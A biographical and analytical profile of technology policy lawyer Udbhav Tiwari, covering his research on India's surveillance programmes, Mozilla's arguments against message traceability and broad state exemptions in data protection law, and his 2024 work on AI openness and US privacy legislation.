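# Udbhav Tiwari: technology policy work in India, at Mozilla and at Signal

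## Career, and early research on state surveillance in India

Udbhav Tiwari is an Indian-trained lawyer who works on technology policy. He is Vice President for Strategy and Global Affairs at Signal, a messaging service, and previously worked at Mozilla, Google and the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), a research organisation in Bengaluru. Most of his public work concerns what governments and companies may learn about users of digital services, and who oversees this.

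He studied for a combined arts and law degree at the West Bengal National University of Juridical Sciences in Kolkata. In *A Fireside Chat* (2024), an interview with the British group OpenUK, he said he first used open source software through the university's student-run internal network. Much of the rest of this outline relies on biographies, all titled *Udbhav Tiwari*, from NASSCOM (the Indian software industry's association), the Aspen Institute (an American policy institute), Carnegie India (the Indian centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace) and CPDP (a data protection conference). The biographies are undated, so they are good evidence for his job titles but poor evidence for dates.

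The earliest dated record of Tiwari at the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) is of his attending a conference in Indore for the organisation from 30 September to 2 October 2016, according to its *Cyber Security Bulletin* (2016). He was a policy officer there when he was about to graduate, according to the NASSCOM biography. He later became a programme manager, and he was still representing CIS in late June 2017. Some time after that he joined Google's public policy team, where he worked on data protection, content regulation and competition.

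Mozilla's *Policy Team Update*, a notice about the last quarter of 2019, introduced Tiwari as its new policy adviser in India, succeeding Amba Kak. That fits his statement in 2024 that he had been at Mozilla "a little under five years". The Aspen biography lists him as both Mozilla's senior manager for global public policy and a nonresident scholar at Carnegie India, a post that has since ended. By 2024 he was Mozilla's Director of Global Product Policy, based in Berlin. The CPDP biography mentions testimony to a US Senate committee and lists him at Signal. It gives no starting date, so the move can only be dated to 2024 or later.

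The three main organisations here have no outside shareholders. CIS is a non-profit that studies the internet and digital technology "from policy and academic perspectives", according to *Stateholder Report Universal Periodic 27th Session* (2016), which it wrote with the campaign group Privacy International. The non-profit Mozilla Foundation wholly owns Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. A non-profit foundation also runs Signal, a free app for messages and calls.

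Two ideas, end-to-end encryption and data minimisation, recur throughout Tiwari's career and underlie Signal's design. Many services encrypt a message only on its way to the company's server, where the company can read it and give a copy to the police. End-to-end encryption prevents this by letting only the sender's and recipient's devices read the message, but it does not by itself hide who wrote to whom, or when. Data minimisation means that a service collects and keeps only the data it needs for a stated purpose, so there are fewer records to seize or steal. At CIS, years before he worked for a company that promotes itself on either idea, Tiwari was trying to establish how much data the Indian state could collect.

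### Cyber security and technical standards

CIS began a research project on Indian cyber security in September 2016 with Hewlett Foundation funding, and Tiwari wrote for it. That October, after reports that attackers might have compromised 3.2 million debit cards at 19 Indian banks, he wrote about how long the banks had known. In December he wrote about the poor security of Indian Twitter accounts, and in May 2017 he explained WannaCry, the malicious program then locking computers around the world for ransom.

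Tiwari's report of 19 November 2016, listed by the Centre for Internet and Society, is about the preventive work, or "proactive mandate", of CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team. CERT-In is the government agency that deals with attacks on computer systems. Indian law requires it to respond to incidents and to do preventive work such as issuing forecasts, alerts and security guidelines.

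He also helped write technical standards, which are shared specifications that companies adopt by choice or because a regulator or customer requires them. According to NASSCOM, he was interested in how international standards could spread consistent practice, especially in developing countries. Carnegie India lists him as a co-rapporteur at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a role that involves jointly leading a line of study and reporting on it. In June 2017 he represented CIS at a panel on an Indian privacy standard. He noted in *BIS LITD 17 Privacy Panel meeting* (2017) that the draft was still confidential. Such confidentiality is normal in standards work and makes any one participant's influence hard to trace.

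The same difficulty applies to "Ethically Aligned Design", a project of the engineers' association IEEE to set out ethical principles for AI and autonomous systems. Carnegie India says Tiwari took an active part. His participation is evidence that he was working on AI before chatbots arrived, but volunteers drafted the principles in committees, so we can infer little from it about his own views on AI at the time.

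### The 2017 post on surveillance technology

The best source for Tiwari's views at the time is *The Design & Technology behind India's Surveillance Programmes*, a long post published under his name on the CIS website on 20 January 2017. Other CIS researchers had already covered the law, and Tiwari set out to describe the programmes' design and technology. The government had published very little about these, citing national security.

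He began with the Central Monitoring System, which he called the state's premier mass surveillance programme. Under the older arrangement, an agency that wanted someone's calls asked the telephone company, and the company supplied them. The new system gives the government "central and direct" access with no third party in between. It works in stages:

- Telecom and internet companies already run interception equipment, because their licences require it. The government orders them to connect that equipment to an extra machine, an Interception Store and Forward server.
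- The server passes what it captures to a Regional Monitoring Centre. Tiwari counted more than 22 of these in operation.
- The regional centres feed the central system, where officials can store, search and analyse material from the whole country.

The material includes voice and video calls, text messages, faxes and unencrypted internet traffic. Tiwari reported that the system had become fully functional in mid-2016 and that its operators had "allegedly" applied data mining and machine learning to call records.

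Taking the company out of the chain matters because an employee who receives each order can notice when one is defective or when there are too many. Officials fairly reply that the same employee can leak a suspect's name. But that risk justifies removing the company only if somebody else checks the orders, and Tiwari complained that nobody did. He noted that none of the programmes had needed any law or policy that was not in force before 2008. *Enemies of the Internet 2014*, a survey of online censorship and surveillance, had similarly concluded that a government research centre had become the main contributor to a mass monitoring system "in the absence of a law authorizing surveillance". Tiwari made his criticism some months before the Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to privacy.

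NATGRID, the National Intelligence Grid, links records that government bodies and others already hold, rather than intercepting communications. The plan was to give 11 security agencies real-time access to 21 sources, among them bank account details, telephone records, passports, vehicle registrations, immigration files and the National Population Register. Joining these records and searching them for patterns produces a description of a person's life, even if each source is harmless on its own. Tiwari also worried about the Crime and Criminal Tracking Network and Systems, a national police database that would hold records from every stage of an investigation, not only convictions. He expected the government to connect it to NATGRID, in which case an intelligence search could turn up a person whom the police had investigated but never charged.

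Two further systems monitor internet traffic in real time. The Lawful Intercept and Monitoring project (LIM) places equipment inside internet providers' networks, between the provider's outward-facing router and its core, so all the provider's traffic passes through it. The equipment searches text and audio for key phrases. A match can raise an alarm or start targeted surveillance of the source, with no court involved and sometimes without the provider's knowledge. NETRA, short for Network Traffic Analysis, is software from a defence research laboratory that also scans traffic for keywords, chiefly for the Intelligence Bureau and the foreign intelligence agency, the Research and Analysis Wing.

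Tiwari ended by asking for transparency, accountability, legal scrutiny and regular security audits of the technology. The request for audits is the most distinctive of these, and even someone who thinks the programmes are necessary could support it. A system that gathers a country's calls and records in one place attracts foreign hackers and tempts politicians to misuse it, and secrecy means that fewer people are looking for its faults.

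Transparency is harder to defend against the security services' usual objection that publishing how a system works helps its targets avoid it. The programmes had a serious purpose. *Security, Surveillance and Data Sharing*, an earlier CIS chapter by Maria Xynou and Elonnai Hickok, traced them to the 2008 terrorist attacks on Mumbai. Most of the practical disagreement is about how much should be public and how much only auditors or judges should see, which Tiwari did not specify.

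### How well the evidence holds up

Tiwari acknowledged the post's main weakness, which is that it relies chiefly on press coverage from between Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in mid-2013 and early 2015, after which little information came out. He reasoned that such programmes take years to build and so were probably still the core of the system. Later accounts give this limited support. A survey by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, written after India passed its data protection act in 2023, describes both the Central Monitoring System and network traffic analysis as working tools. NATGRID, which was stuck in its first phase in late 2015, now handles nearly 45,000 queries a month and is open to state police as well as central agencies, according to Insights on India's *NATGRID and the architecture of surveillance* (2026). That source is a study guide,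 so its figure is weaker evidence than an official one, but the change it describes is in the direction Tiwari expected.

The paper shows signs of haste. Tiwari announced eight programmes but listed only six, and he never described one of those, the New Media Wing. He left out the state-level Internet Monitoring Systems that Xynou and Hickok had included, and he misdated the Mumbai attacks to September 2011. He also wrote that the government operates the whole LIM apparatus independently of internet providers, then wrote a paragraph later that providers often operate it on the government's behalf. Both may be true at different sites, but who operates it determines whether a company is in a position to notice abuse.

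The more serious problem is that Tiwari described NETRA's capacity inconsistently. He argued that India combined some of the world's widest surveillance powers with weak technology. His main evidence was NETRA's capacity of 300 terabytes, which he called a "miniscule fragment" of the 83 petabytes of daily traffic forecast for India. Earlier in the same post, however, he gave the capacity as a speed, with 1,000 nodes for each agency, each analysing 300 gigabytes per second, or 300 terabytes per second in all. Eighty-three petabytes a day is a little under one terabyte per second, so on that reading one agency's NETRA could process about 300 times the country's traffic.

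He took the figures from articles in the *Economic Times*. A January 2014 Press Trust of India report, published by Rediff as *Govt to play Big Brother with spy system 'Netra' soon*, mentions neither a speed nor nodes. According to the report, an inter-ministerial group favoured giving up to three security agencies 300 gigabytes of storage for intercepted traffic, and the remaining law enforcement agencies another 100 gigabytes.

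| What the figure means | Where it appears | Compared with 83 petabytes a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 terabytes processed per second | Tiwari, describing NETRA | A full day's traffic in under five minutes |
| 300 terabytes in total | Tiwari, comparing India with other countries | About 0.4 per cent of a day's traffic |
| 300 gigabytes of storage | Rediff | About a third of a second of traffic |

The figure most likely refers to storage, since buying a system that could process 300 times the national traffic would have been absurd. But limited storage would not show that the search was narrow, because a keyword scanner inspects everything and keeps only what matches. *What Happens When We Add More Byte To India's Espionage Infrastructure*, published by Business Insider India at the time, called such reports of the storage figure "quite sketchy" because the agencies knew they would be dealing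 with petabytes. Tiwari's comparison with PRISM, the American programme for obtaining data from internet companies, is also flawed, because he compared the Americans' supposed storage capacity with a number that he had earlier given as a processing rate.

Tiwari's conclusion is sounder than his arithmetic, because separate reporting supports it. In *Myopic Netra* (2015), an article for the magazine *Governance Now*, Pratap Vikram Singh found that the system had largely failed to deliver. It could not read encrypted traffic, including that of Gmail, Facebook, Twitter and WhatsApp. The agencies also lacked the hardware for the volume of traffic passing through India's international gateways, and a former senior scientist at the National Technical Research Organisation, India's technical intelligence agency, told Singh that none of them had the staff or equipment to monitor the internet. A police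 officer, however, described their resources for monitoring ordinary mobile calls as adequate. Indian surveillance in 2015 was therefore strong on telephones but weak on the internet, and encryption accounts for much of the weakness. Tiwari missed this because he supposed that most of the programmes' capacity went into decryption and storage, when by Singh's account the agencies could not decrypt the traffic at all.

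Singh's sources wanted to fix this weakness with better coordination, more skilled officers and a national centre for cryptology. Tiwari instead thought that a system which intrudes on everyone and catches little is hard to justify as proportionate, although he conceded that nobody outside government had the information to settle the point. Singh's article also shows why pressure would next fall on the companies that run encrypted services. An agency that cannot read the traffic has to ask the company for help, and that works only while the company can read the messages or has kept the records.

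### The Srikrishna Committee

In July 2017, the Indian government asked a committee of experts led by B. N. Srikrishna, a retired Supreme Court judge, to propose a data protection law. The committee submitted its report and a draft bill a year later. Carnegie India states that the report cited Tiwari's work on mass surveillance, but it does not name the piece. A citation alone would not show that his research changed the committee's recommendations.

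The committee's recommendations on surveillance were close to what he had asked for. They would have let the state process personal data for security purposes only where this was necessary and proportionate, and done under a law that met constitutional tests. Firstpost reported that the committee also urged the government to pass a law on oversight of intelligence gathering "expeditiously". An earlier draft was more specific than Tiwari's post. According to The Caravan, the draft called for parliamentary oversight and for a judge to approve in advance every request to access personal data or metadata without the person's consent.

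*A Free and Fair Digital Economy*, a summary by the People's Archive of Rural India, notes that the bill the government introduced in parliament in December 2019 differed from the committee's. By then Tiwari was at Mozilla, where his job came to include work on the bill's exemptions for the state.

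## Mozilla's case against message tracing and broad state exemptions in India

When Tiwari succeeded Amba Kak at Mozilla in late 2019, he inherited two disputes with the Indian government, one over the data protection bill and one over intermediaries, the companies that carry or host other people's content, such as messengers and social networks. Kak had already set out much of Mozilla's position on intermediaries, and Tiwari's main post on the subject, from March 2021, repeats some of her sentences from January 2019 almost word for word. It is therefore safer to treat the arguments as Mozilla's, which Tiwari developed and signed, than as his own.

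### The rules for intermediaries

Section 79 of the Information Technology Act 2000 protects an intermediary from liability for what its users post if it meets certain conditions. In 2015 the Supreme Court held, in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*, that a company has to remove content only when a court or a government agency tells it to. A company that loses this "safe harbour" may be liable for any message it carries, so the conditions in effect regulate the whole industry.

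In December 2018 the IT ministry proposed much heavier conditions, which Kak described in Mozilla's *India attempts to turn online companies into censors and undermines security* (2019). Every intermediary, from social networks to internet providers, would have had to find and remove "unlawful" content without waiting for an order. Services would also have had to tell government agencies who had created or sent an item. In support, the government cited lynchings that followed false rumours. Kak accepted that such content does harm, but expected companies facing liability to delete lawful posts too, and smaller companies to suffer most.

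The government had promised the Supreme Court that it would issue the final rules by 15 January 2020. On 7 January, Mozilla, GitHub (which hosts software code) and Cloudflare (which carries and protects web traffic) wrote to the IT minister, Ravi Shankar Prasad. They mainly asked the government to let the public see the final version before it became law. In the extract that Mozilla (2020) published under Tiwari's byline, they also warned that a startup would have to build expensive filters and "hire an army of lawyers".

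The government issued the rules in February 2021, more than a year late, and without first publishing the new draft. In Mozilla's *India’s new intermediary liability and digital media regulations* (2021), Tiwari credited the ministry with several improvements. The heaviest duties now applied only to "significant" social media intermediaries, those with 5 million or more registered users in India. The duty to filter content automatically was reduced to a duty to "endeavor" to do so for a few categories, such as child sexual abuse material.

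He still wanted the ministry to withdraw the rules and consult again. The rules gave every intermediary 36 hours to take down content and 72 hours to hand over user data, and he argued that small companies would comply without checking whether a demand was lawful. His objection to a third deadline is less convincing. Intermediaries must remove non-consensual sexual images within 24 hours of a complaint by the victim, and Tiwari called this overbroad because no court or agency has to order it. But such images can spread in hours, and a right of appeal for the person who posted them would address most of his concern without making victims wait.

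### Why an encrypted service cannot name the first sender

Rule 4(2) imposes traceability, a legal duty on a messaging service to identify who first sent a given message. The police want to know where a message started. They will usually have the text already, from a seized phone or a recipient, as Biyani and Choudhury (2021) pointed out in *Internet Impact Brief*.

Suppose Asha writes a rumour and sends it to Bilal, who forwards it to Chitra, who shows it to the police. Under end-to-end encryption, the service carried two blocks of scrambled data, one from Asha to Bilal and one from Bilal to Chitra. The blocks were encrypted with different keys, so nothing in the data shows that they contain the same words, and the service cannot unscramble them later. The security researcher Anand Venkatanarayanan explained to MediaNama (2021) that a well-designed messenger changes its keys for each message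 or session, so that one stolen key does not expose a whole conversation. The service may know that Bilal contacted Chitra at a certain time, but it cannot tell that he forwarded Asha's rumour.

In 2021 officials suggested a way round this, which The News Minute's *Union govt wants to track WhatsApp chat without breaking encryption, here’s how* reported. WhatsApp would give every message a hash, a short fingerprint that an algorithm computes from the text. The officials gave only an outline, but a working system would need roughly these steps:

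1. Before encrypting a message, the sender's app computes its hash.
2. The app sends the hash to the service, which stores it with the sender's account and the time.
3. When an order arrives with the text of an unlawful message, the service computes the hash of that text.
4. The service searches its library for the earliest match and names the account.

But hash algorithms are designed to give completely different results for slightly different inputs. In an example from the Internet Society (2024), the fingerprint of "Hello" under SHA-256, a common algorithm, begins 185f8db3, while that of "hello" begins 2cf24dba. If Bilal corrects a spelling mistake or adds a full stop before passing the rumour on, the library gains a new entry under his name, and a search for the version that reached Chitra finds him, not Asha. Anyone who wants to avoid detection can make such a change on purpose, so the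 method works best against people who are not trying to hide.

Hashing the encrypted data would be no better, because the same text could then produce different hashes, as ARTICLE 19 (2022) noted. The app therefore has to hash the readable text. This also threatens privacy, because anyone who holds the library can hash a guessed sentence, such as the slogan of a planned protest, and look up every account that sent it.

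The other proposal came from V. Kamakoti, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology, Madras. Each message would carry a tag containing its originator's encrypted identity, and the service would hold the key and use it only when ordered. Senders would mark each message as "forwardable" or not, and anyone who forwarded a message marked not forwardable would count as its originator. The tag survives small edits better than a hash does, if the app keeps it attached. But someone who copies the text into a new message still starts a new chain, and anyone who steals the key can identify every originator.

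Even a perfect match might identify the wrong person. Biyani and Choudhury interpreted "first originator" as whoever first introduced the message to that service, who could have copied it from a website. If the message came from abroad, Rule 4(2) treats the first sender within India as the originator, even if that person only forwarded it.

### The government's case and the reply

The government's position was narrower than its critics sometimes implied. Only a court, or the authority that can order interception under Section 69 of the Act, may demand a trace. The order must concern an offence against the sovereignty or security of India, its relations with other states or public order, incitement to such an offence, or an offence punishable by at least five years in prison that involves rape, sexually explicit material or child sexual abuse material. The authority may not order a trace if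 a less intrusive method would work, and the service does not have to disclose any message's content.

WhatsApp challenged the rule in court as it took effect in May 2021. The ministry replied that no fundamental right is absolute. It added, according to Udayavani's *New IT rules not against privacy* (2021), that Britain, the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Canada all require companies to allow lawful interception, and that India was asking for "significantly much less". Prasad promised that ordinary users would notice no change. He also considered the encryption argument misplaced because, as Republic World quoted him, "it is WhatsApp's responsibility to find a technical solution". The ministry fairly pointed out that WhatsApp was willing to share data with its parent company, Facebook, while refusing to help investigators, though this criticism does not apply to a service that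 shares no data with anyone.

The safeguards limit who can ask for a trace, but not what the service has to record. Nobody knows in advance which message will start a riot, so the service has to keep records on every message to be able to trace one. This is why Tiwari appealed to data minimisation, which the same ministry had endorsed in its draft data protection bill. The comparison with other countries is weak for the same reason. An interception order normally names a suspect and applies from then on, whereas a trace starts from a message and requires past records about people nobody suspected.

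The harm to security is harder to measure. ARTICLE 19 pointed out that people who run power grids, transport and banks often do so from personal phones that rely on this encryption. A record of who sent what would attract foreign spies for the same reason as the central databases Tiwari described in 2017.

Whether tracing "breaks" encryption depends partly on how "breaks" is defined. WhatsApp told the court that it does. Tiwari made the weaker claim that services would have to store additional sensitive information, break end-to-end encryption, or both, and his argument needs no more than that. With a hash library, messages would still be encrypted, but the service could confirm that a particular person had sent a particular text, which is much of what encryption is supposed to prevent.

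The courts had not settled the matter as of the latest press reports. In March 2024 the Supreme Court transferred a batch of related petitions to the Delhi High Court, according to Supreme Today's *WhatsApp threatens to exit India over encryption rules* (2024). WhatsApp wants that court to declare Rule 4(2) unconstitutional and beyond the powers the Act gives the government. At a hearing in April, its lawyer told the judges that no other country had such a rule, and the court listed the case for 14 August 2024, according to Udayavani's *Delhi HC adjourns hearing on Facebook, WhatsApp pleas challenging IT rules* (2024). The 2021 rules in general remain in use. In April 2026 the same court sent users with banned WhatsApp accounts to the rules' complaints procedure, LiveLaw's *Delhi High Court Directs Advocates To Approach Appellate Panel Under IT Rules* (2026) reported.

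### A data protection law with an exit for the state

When the government circulated its data protection bill in December 2019, Tiwari said in a Mozilla press release that it would deliver "real privacy" from companies but was "a dramatic step backwards" on government surveillance. According to Mozilla's unsigned post *India’s new data protection bill* (2019), the bill would have required companies to limit what data they collected and why, and allowed people to have their data corrected or erased.

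Section 35 of the 2019 bill dropped the Srikrishna Committee's limits on processing for security and let the government exempt any agency from any part of the law. In a submission to a parliamentary committee, published by Mozilla (2020), Tiwari and Jochai Ben-Avie, Mozilla's head of international policy, objected, arguing that the Supreme Court's 2017 privacy judgment had made necessity and proportionality constitutional requirements.

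They also made an argument about trade. The European Union lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protection it judges adequate, and they thought India could hardly qualify if its government, the country's largest data processor, could exempt itself. They warned that the EU's top court might soon strike down Privacy Shield, an agreement on data transfers to the United States, because of American surveillance, and the court did so that July.

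Tiwari and Ben-Avie overstated the power by calling it "unrestricted". The bill tied exemptions to grounds such as state security and public order, as The Citizen's *A Commodity So Lucrative It Will Encourage Data Breaches* noted. But the grounds were broad, and the government would have decided when they applied. Some of Mozilla's other requests also served its own interests. For example, it wanted to drop the rule that a large company's data protection officer must be based in India, and to let companies process data without separate consent where a contract made this necessary.

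Defenders of the exemptions thought critics were ignoring ordinary government work. Open's *Digital Reckoning*, an article on a later draft, argued that many of the exemptions were necessary for court proceedings, investigations and law and order. That is true, but a proportionality test would not stop such work. By Mozilla's reading, the 2019 bill still applied the test to the police but not to bodies exempted under Section 35, so the government evidently thought investigators could work under it.

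The government dropped the bill in August 2022 and published a shorter draft later that year. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act became law on 11 August 2023, with the exemptions for the state that the government wanted.

| Text | Limit on exemptions for state security | Who chooses the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's draft, 2018 | Necessary, proportionate and under a law passed by parliament | A committee with judicial and outside members |
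| Bill, 2019 | Government may exempt any agency, on listed grounds | A committee from the executive alone |
| Act, 2023 | Government may exempt any state body it names, on similar grounds | The central government |

Section 17 of the Act contains the exemptions and also lets the government excuse chosen companies, including startups, from some duties. Tech Policy Press' *India's Data Protection Act* raised the concern that this power would cover private firms working with the state. Parliament did, however, leave out two provisions that Mozilla had opposed, one on verifying the identity of social media users and one on forcing companies to hand over non-personal data. Other groups had opposed them too.

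Most of the Act is not yet in force. The detailed rules, which the government issued in November 2025, added no proportionality test for the security exemption. The provisions that create the Data Protection Board, which will hear complaints, took effect at once. On the timetable published then, companies' main duties, individuals' rights and Section 17 itself take effect in May 2027, so until then the state has few obligations to be exempt from.

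### Beyond India

By July 2022 Tiwari was a senior manager for global public policy and was working on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let companies use data while exposing less of it. That month Mozilla sent comments on these technologies to the White House science office. Mozilla's *RFI Response* (2022) names Tiwari and Jenn Taylor Hodges, Mozilla's head of US public policy, as contacts, and both signed the post announcing it on Mozilla's *Open Policy & Advocacy* blog.

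The comments deal mainly with advertising and with multi-party computation, in which several servers calculate a total without any of them seeing the individual entries. For example, Mozilla could use it to count how many Firefox users had a certain website blocked. To report a 1, meaning the site was blocked, a browser picks a random number, say 58, and sends 58 to one server and −57 to another. Neither number alone reveals the browser's answer. Each server adds up the numbers it receives from all the browsers, and the two sums together give the correct count. Mozilla had tested a more elaborate system of this kind, Prio, developed by researchers at Stanford, and it and Meta had proposed another for measuring whether advertisements work.

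This design tries to ensure that nobody can answer questions about an individual user, whereas a hash library lets one company do so for any user. Mozilla acknowledged that the protection fails if the servers' operators pool their numbers. It wanted governance rules and incentives to keep operators independent of one another, and public support for a wider range of operators, since few organisations besides Apple, Google and Meta had the expertise. It also wanted open standards bodies to settle the designs before a dominant company imposed its own. Mozilla had an interest in the matter because it was developing the technology it recommended, but it told the science office that technical work would not be enough without regulation.

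Tiwari objected to another compulsory software change in June 2023, when France proposed making browsers block websites to fight fraud. He called the plan "well-intentioned yet dangerous" because browser makers would have to build a blocking capability that did not yet exist.

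## Openness in AI and a US privacy law: the case made at Mozilla

In 2024 Tiwari turned to AI, where Mozilla wanted developers to publish more of what goes into their systems but also wanted a law to restrict the personal data they collect. Tiwari argued for openness in a paper that March and for a privacy law before a US Senate committee in July. re:publica, a German conference on digital society, also lists him as a speaker from his time at Mozilla.

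### The Columbia Convening

On 29 February 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought together over 40 people from AI companies, non-profit laboratories and civil society groups to discuss what "open" should mean in AI. In ordinary software, it has a fairly settled meaning: anyone may read, change and share the code. An AI system has more parts. Developers run training code over a large dataset to produce weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. These parts, together with the software and hardware that run the model, make up the AI stack. A company can publish some of them and keep the rest secret. A model is "open-weight" if anyone can download and run its trained weights.

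In *Policy Readout*, Tiwari (2024) summarised the discussion for policymakers. Mozilla lists the paper under his name, while the Open Source Initiative's *OSI participates in Columbia Convening on openness and AI; first readouts available* calls him the paper's editor. The paper reports the participants' views, so he may not have held all of them.

The readout lists ten benefits of openness. Some concern research and business: scientists can reproduce each other's results, developers can build on shared work, models take fewer resources to train and run, new firms can compete, and buyers can avoid depending on one supplier. Others concern oversight: outsiders can look for bias and security faults, regulators get better tools, and a wider range of people can shape the models.

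The tenth benefit, that people harmed by an automated decision can challenge it, is the least convincing. If a bank refuses a loan on a model's advice, the applicant needs to know that the bank used a model, what information it entered and where to appeal. Publishing the model wouldn't provide any of this information, and a law could require the bank to disclose it even if the model stayed secret.

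The readout is more useful where it takes the stack apart and weighs openness for each component:

| Component | Main benefits of opening it | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Others can reproduce and audit the work | Exposes trade secrets; may help malicious users |
| Datasets | Outsiders can look for bias | May expose personal information or spread harmful content |
| Weights | Independent testing; adaptation to other languages and cultures | Malicious alteration; unauthorised use |
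| Documentation | Fair comparison of models; more warning of misuse | May reveal sensitive details or create false trust |
| Distribution terms | Staged release; clear rules on acceptable use | Wide access raises legal and ethical problems; strict terms may deter safety research |
| Guardrails | Public testing of safety techniques | Attackers learn how to get round them |

A hospital, for example, could publish its training code and keep its patients' records private. But the entry on weights leaves out the main argument for restricting their release, which is that a developer cannot take them back afterwards.

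Many of the readout's 13 recommendations would help open developers, including public research money, cheaper access to computing power and tougher antitrust rules. Others would add duties. The most demanding would require risk assessments for certain AI applications before wide deployment and let regulators review them. Independent audits would probably start as voluntary standards and later be required by law. In his 2024 interview with OpenUK, Tiwari said people agreed that open source should not be a way to avoid regulatory obligations. For an open-weight model, an assessment "before wide deployment" has to come before release, because afterwards the developer no longer controls who deploys it.

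### Whether openness is a matter of degree

Tiwari told OpenUK that the Convening had shown openness in AI to be "a spectrum". Its longer paper, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024), takes a similar approach, describing what developers can open and deliberately setting no minimum. The paper sorts earlier work into three groups. Some researchers place models on a scale, such as one with six levels from fully closed to fully open. Others score models, including a Radboud University project that uses 13 criteria. A third group treats openness as a yes-or-no property.

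The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, also defines open source AI. Version 1.0 of its AI definition requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. To make that possible, the developer must release not only the weights but also the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, volunteers found in trials that models such as Pythia and OLMo met the definition, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not.

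Training data was the most contentious issue. Tiwari listed it among the points on which participants differed: some wanted developers to publish the data, and others thought a list of it was enough. The Open Source Initiative chose a compromise that lets developers describe data they cannot lawfully share, such as medical records. Critics reply that nobody can fully reproduce or check a system without its data. The Open Source Initiative answers that requiring developers to share all training data would confine open source AI to a tiny niche of systems trained only on open data.

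The scale suits a developer deciding what to publish, who should weigh each component separately, as the readout does. But a law that gives open source developers a grant or an exemption needs a yes-or-no test for who qualifies, and companies that publish only their weights will want to be included. The readout's first recommendation was for standard definitions of openness, so its participants evidently saw the need for a cutoff.

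### The argument to the Senate

Tiwari testified before the Senate Commerce Committee on 11 July 2024. The other witnesses were Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington; Morgan Reed, president of the App Association, which represents small software firms; and Amba Kak, Tiwari's predecessor at Mozilla in India, who by then co-directed the AI Now Institute.

Tiwari's written statement, *The Need to Protect Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant* (2024), began with how AI changes companies' incentives. Models need a great deal of data, so a company gains from holding data that its rivals lack. Technology companies therefore have a reason to collect more data from their users, and data brokers have a reason to gather more personal information to sell. A company that collects less risks falling behind its competitors. Tiwari argued that without a law, the result is a "race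 to the bottom".

The official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Need to Protect Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant* (2025), contains some support for this. Kak said Google and Meta had changed their terms of service so they could use people's data for AI. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the committee, cited a projection that developers might run out of new high-quality public data as early as 2026, which would make private data more valuable.

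Tiwari concluded that Congress should pass a federal privacy law with data minimisation at its core. He was less clear about how this would work for AI. His statement listed informed consent as a way to achieve minimisation, but people can consent to a company collecting far more than it needs. He gave a better account when Senator Jerry Moran questioned him, saying that relying purely on consent had proved ineffective because ordinary people cannot know everything that may happen to their data. The law should therefore forbid some practices even if the customer has agreed to them.

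A harder objection is that a company that wants to train a general-purpose model could claim to "need" almost any data, since almost any data might improve the model. One answer, from Kak's testimony, is to tie data to the purpose for which the company first collected it. She gave an example in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, penalised Amazon for storing children's voiceprints and rejected its defence that it would use them to improve its Alexa assistant. Tiwari's definition of minimisation also mentions specific purposes, but he did not explain how strictly to interpret them in law.

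Senator Peter Welch asked whether people should opt in before a company trains AI on their data or opt out afterwards. Tiwari wanted people to have both a choice at the start and a right to withdraw at any time. Withdrawal is difficult to honour because, as Basdevant and colleagues pointed out, there seems to be no trivial way to remove a piece of information from a trained model without retraining the whole system. This makes limits on collection more important, since they apply before the data reaches the model.

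### Translation on the user's own device

Tiwari also asked for investment in privacy-enhancing technologies, so that companies would have less reason to collect data. His clearest example was the translation feature in Firefox.

Suppose a woman in Ohio opens a page about a disease on a Spanish clinic's website. An ordinary online translator would send the text to a company's server, and the company could keep a record of what she read. Firefox instead downloads a translation model to her computer and translates the page there, so neither the page's address nor its contents goes to Mozilla or another translation company. The clinic's website can still see that somebody has visited.

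Translation is a favourable case for data minimisation, because the user gets her translation without giving up any data. Other AI products are harder to build this way. Translating between two languages takes a fairly small model, while the most capable systems need much more computing power than a laptop has. Running a model on the device also protects only the person using it, not the people whose writing the developer used to train it. Tiwari mentioned differential privacy, which can help them by adding random noise so that a system's results reveal little about any one person, though the noise usually makes the results somewhat less accurate.

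In written answers after the hearing, he argued that companies have little incentive to invest in such techniques without a law. Mozilla had an interest in this market because it had recently bought Anonym. The firm measures whether advertisements work by processing data in protected computing environments, where none of the companies involved can see it.

### The fight over the bill

All four witnesses wanted a federal privacy law, but they disagreed about the proposed American Privacy Rights Act, which Cantwell and Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers had drafted that April. It would have required data minimisation, let people opt out of automated decisions about matters such as jobs and housing, and overridden many state privacy laws.

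Kak supported the bill, mainly because its limits would apply regardless of what consumers had agreed to. Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, thought it gave the FTC far too much power. He also feared that officials would use its civil rights provisions to police speech, and said that giant companies would benefit at the expense of small ones. Reed objected that the small businesses the bill exempted would also lose its protection from state laws, so a bicycle shop with customers in several states would have to follow each state's rules. He also warned that if individuals could sue, unscrupulous lawyers would demand settlements from small firms that could not afford to fight.

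Tiwari's prepared testimony urged Congress to pass a binding law but did not mention this bill. In a written answer he said that a patchwork of state laws favours large companies, and that Mozilla supported strong state laws as well as a strong federal standard. He did not say whether the federal law should override stricter state ones, which left his guidance on the compromises needed to pass a law weaker than his case for having one. Calo said more directly that he would ideally let states go further, but thought it very difficult to run large global systems differently in each state.

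He also relied heavily on an argument about competitiveness. He told Senator John Hickenlooper that at least 140 countries had national privacy laws, and that American companies were at a disadvantage because customers now choose products for their privacy. He gave Firefox as an example, but it is a poor one, since far more people use Google's Chrome. Cruz argued the reverse, saying that the American and European economies were roughly equal in 1993 and that the American one was now nearly 50 per cent larger, partly because Congress had left the internet alone. Many other things affect that gap, and Europe's current privacy law took effect only in 2018. Neither comparison is good evidence of how a US privacy law would affect growth, and the harm it would prevent is a better argument for one.

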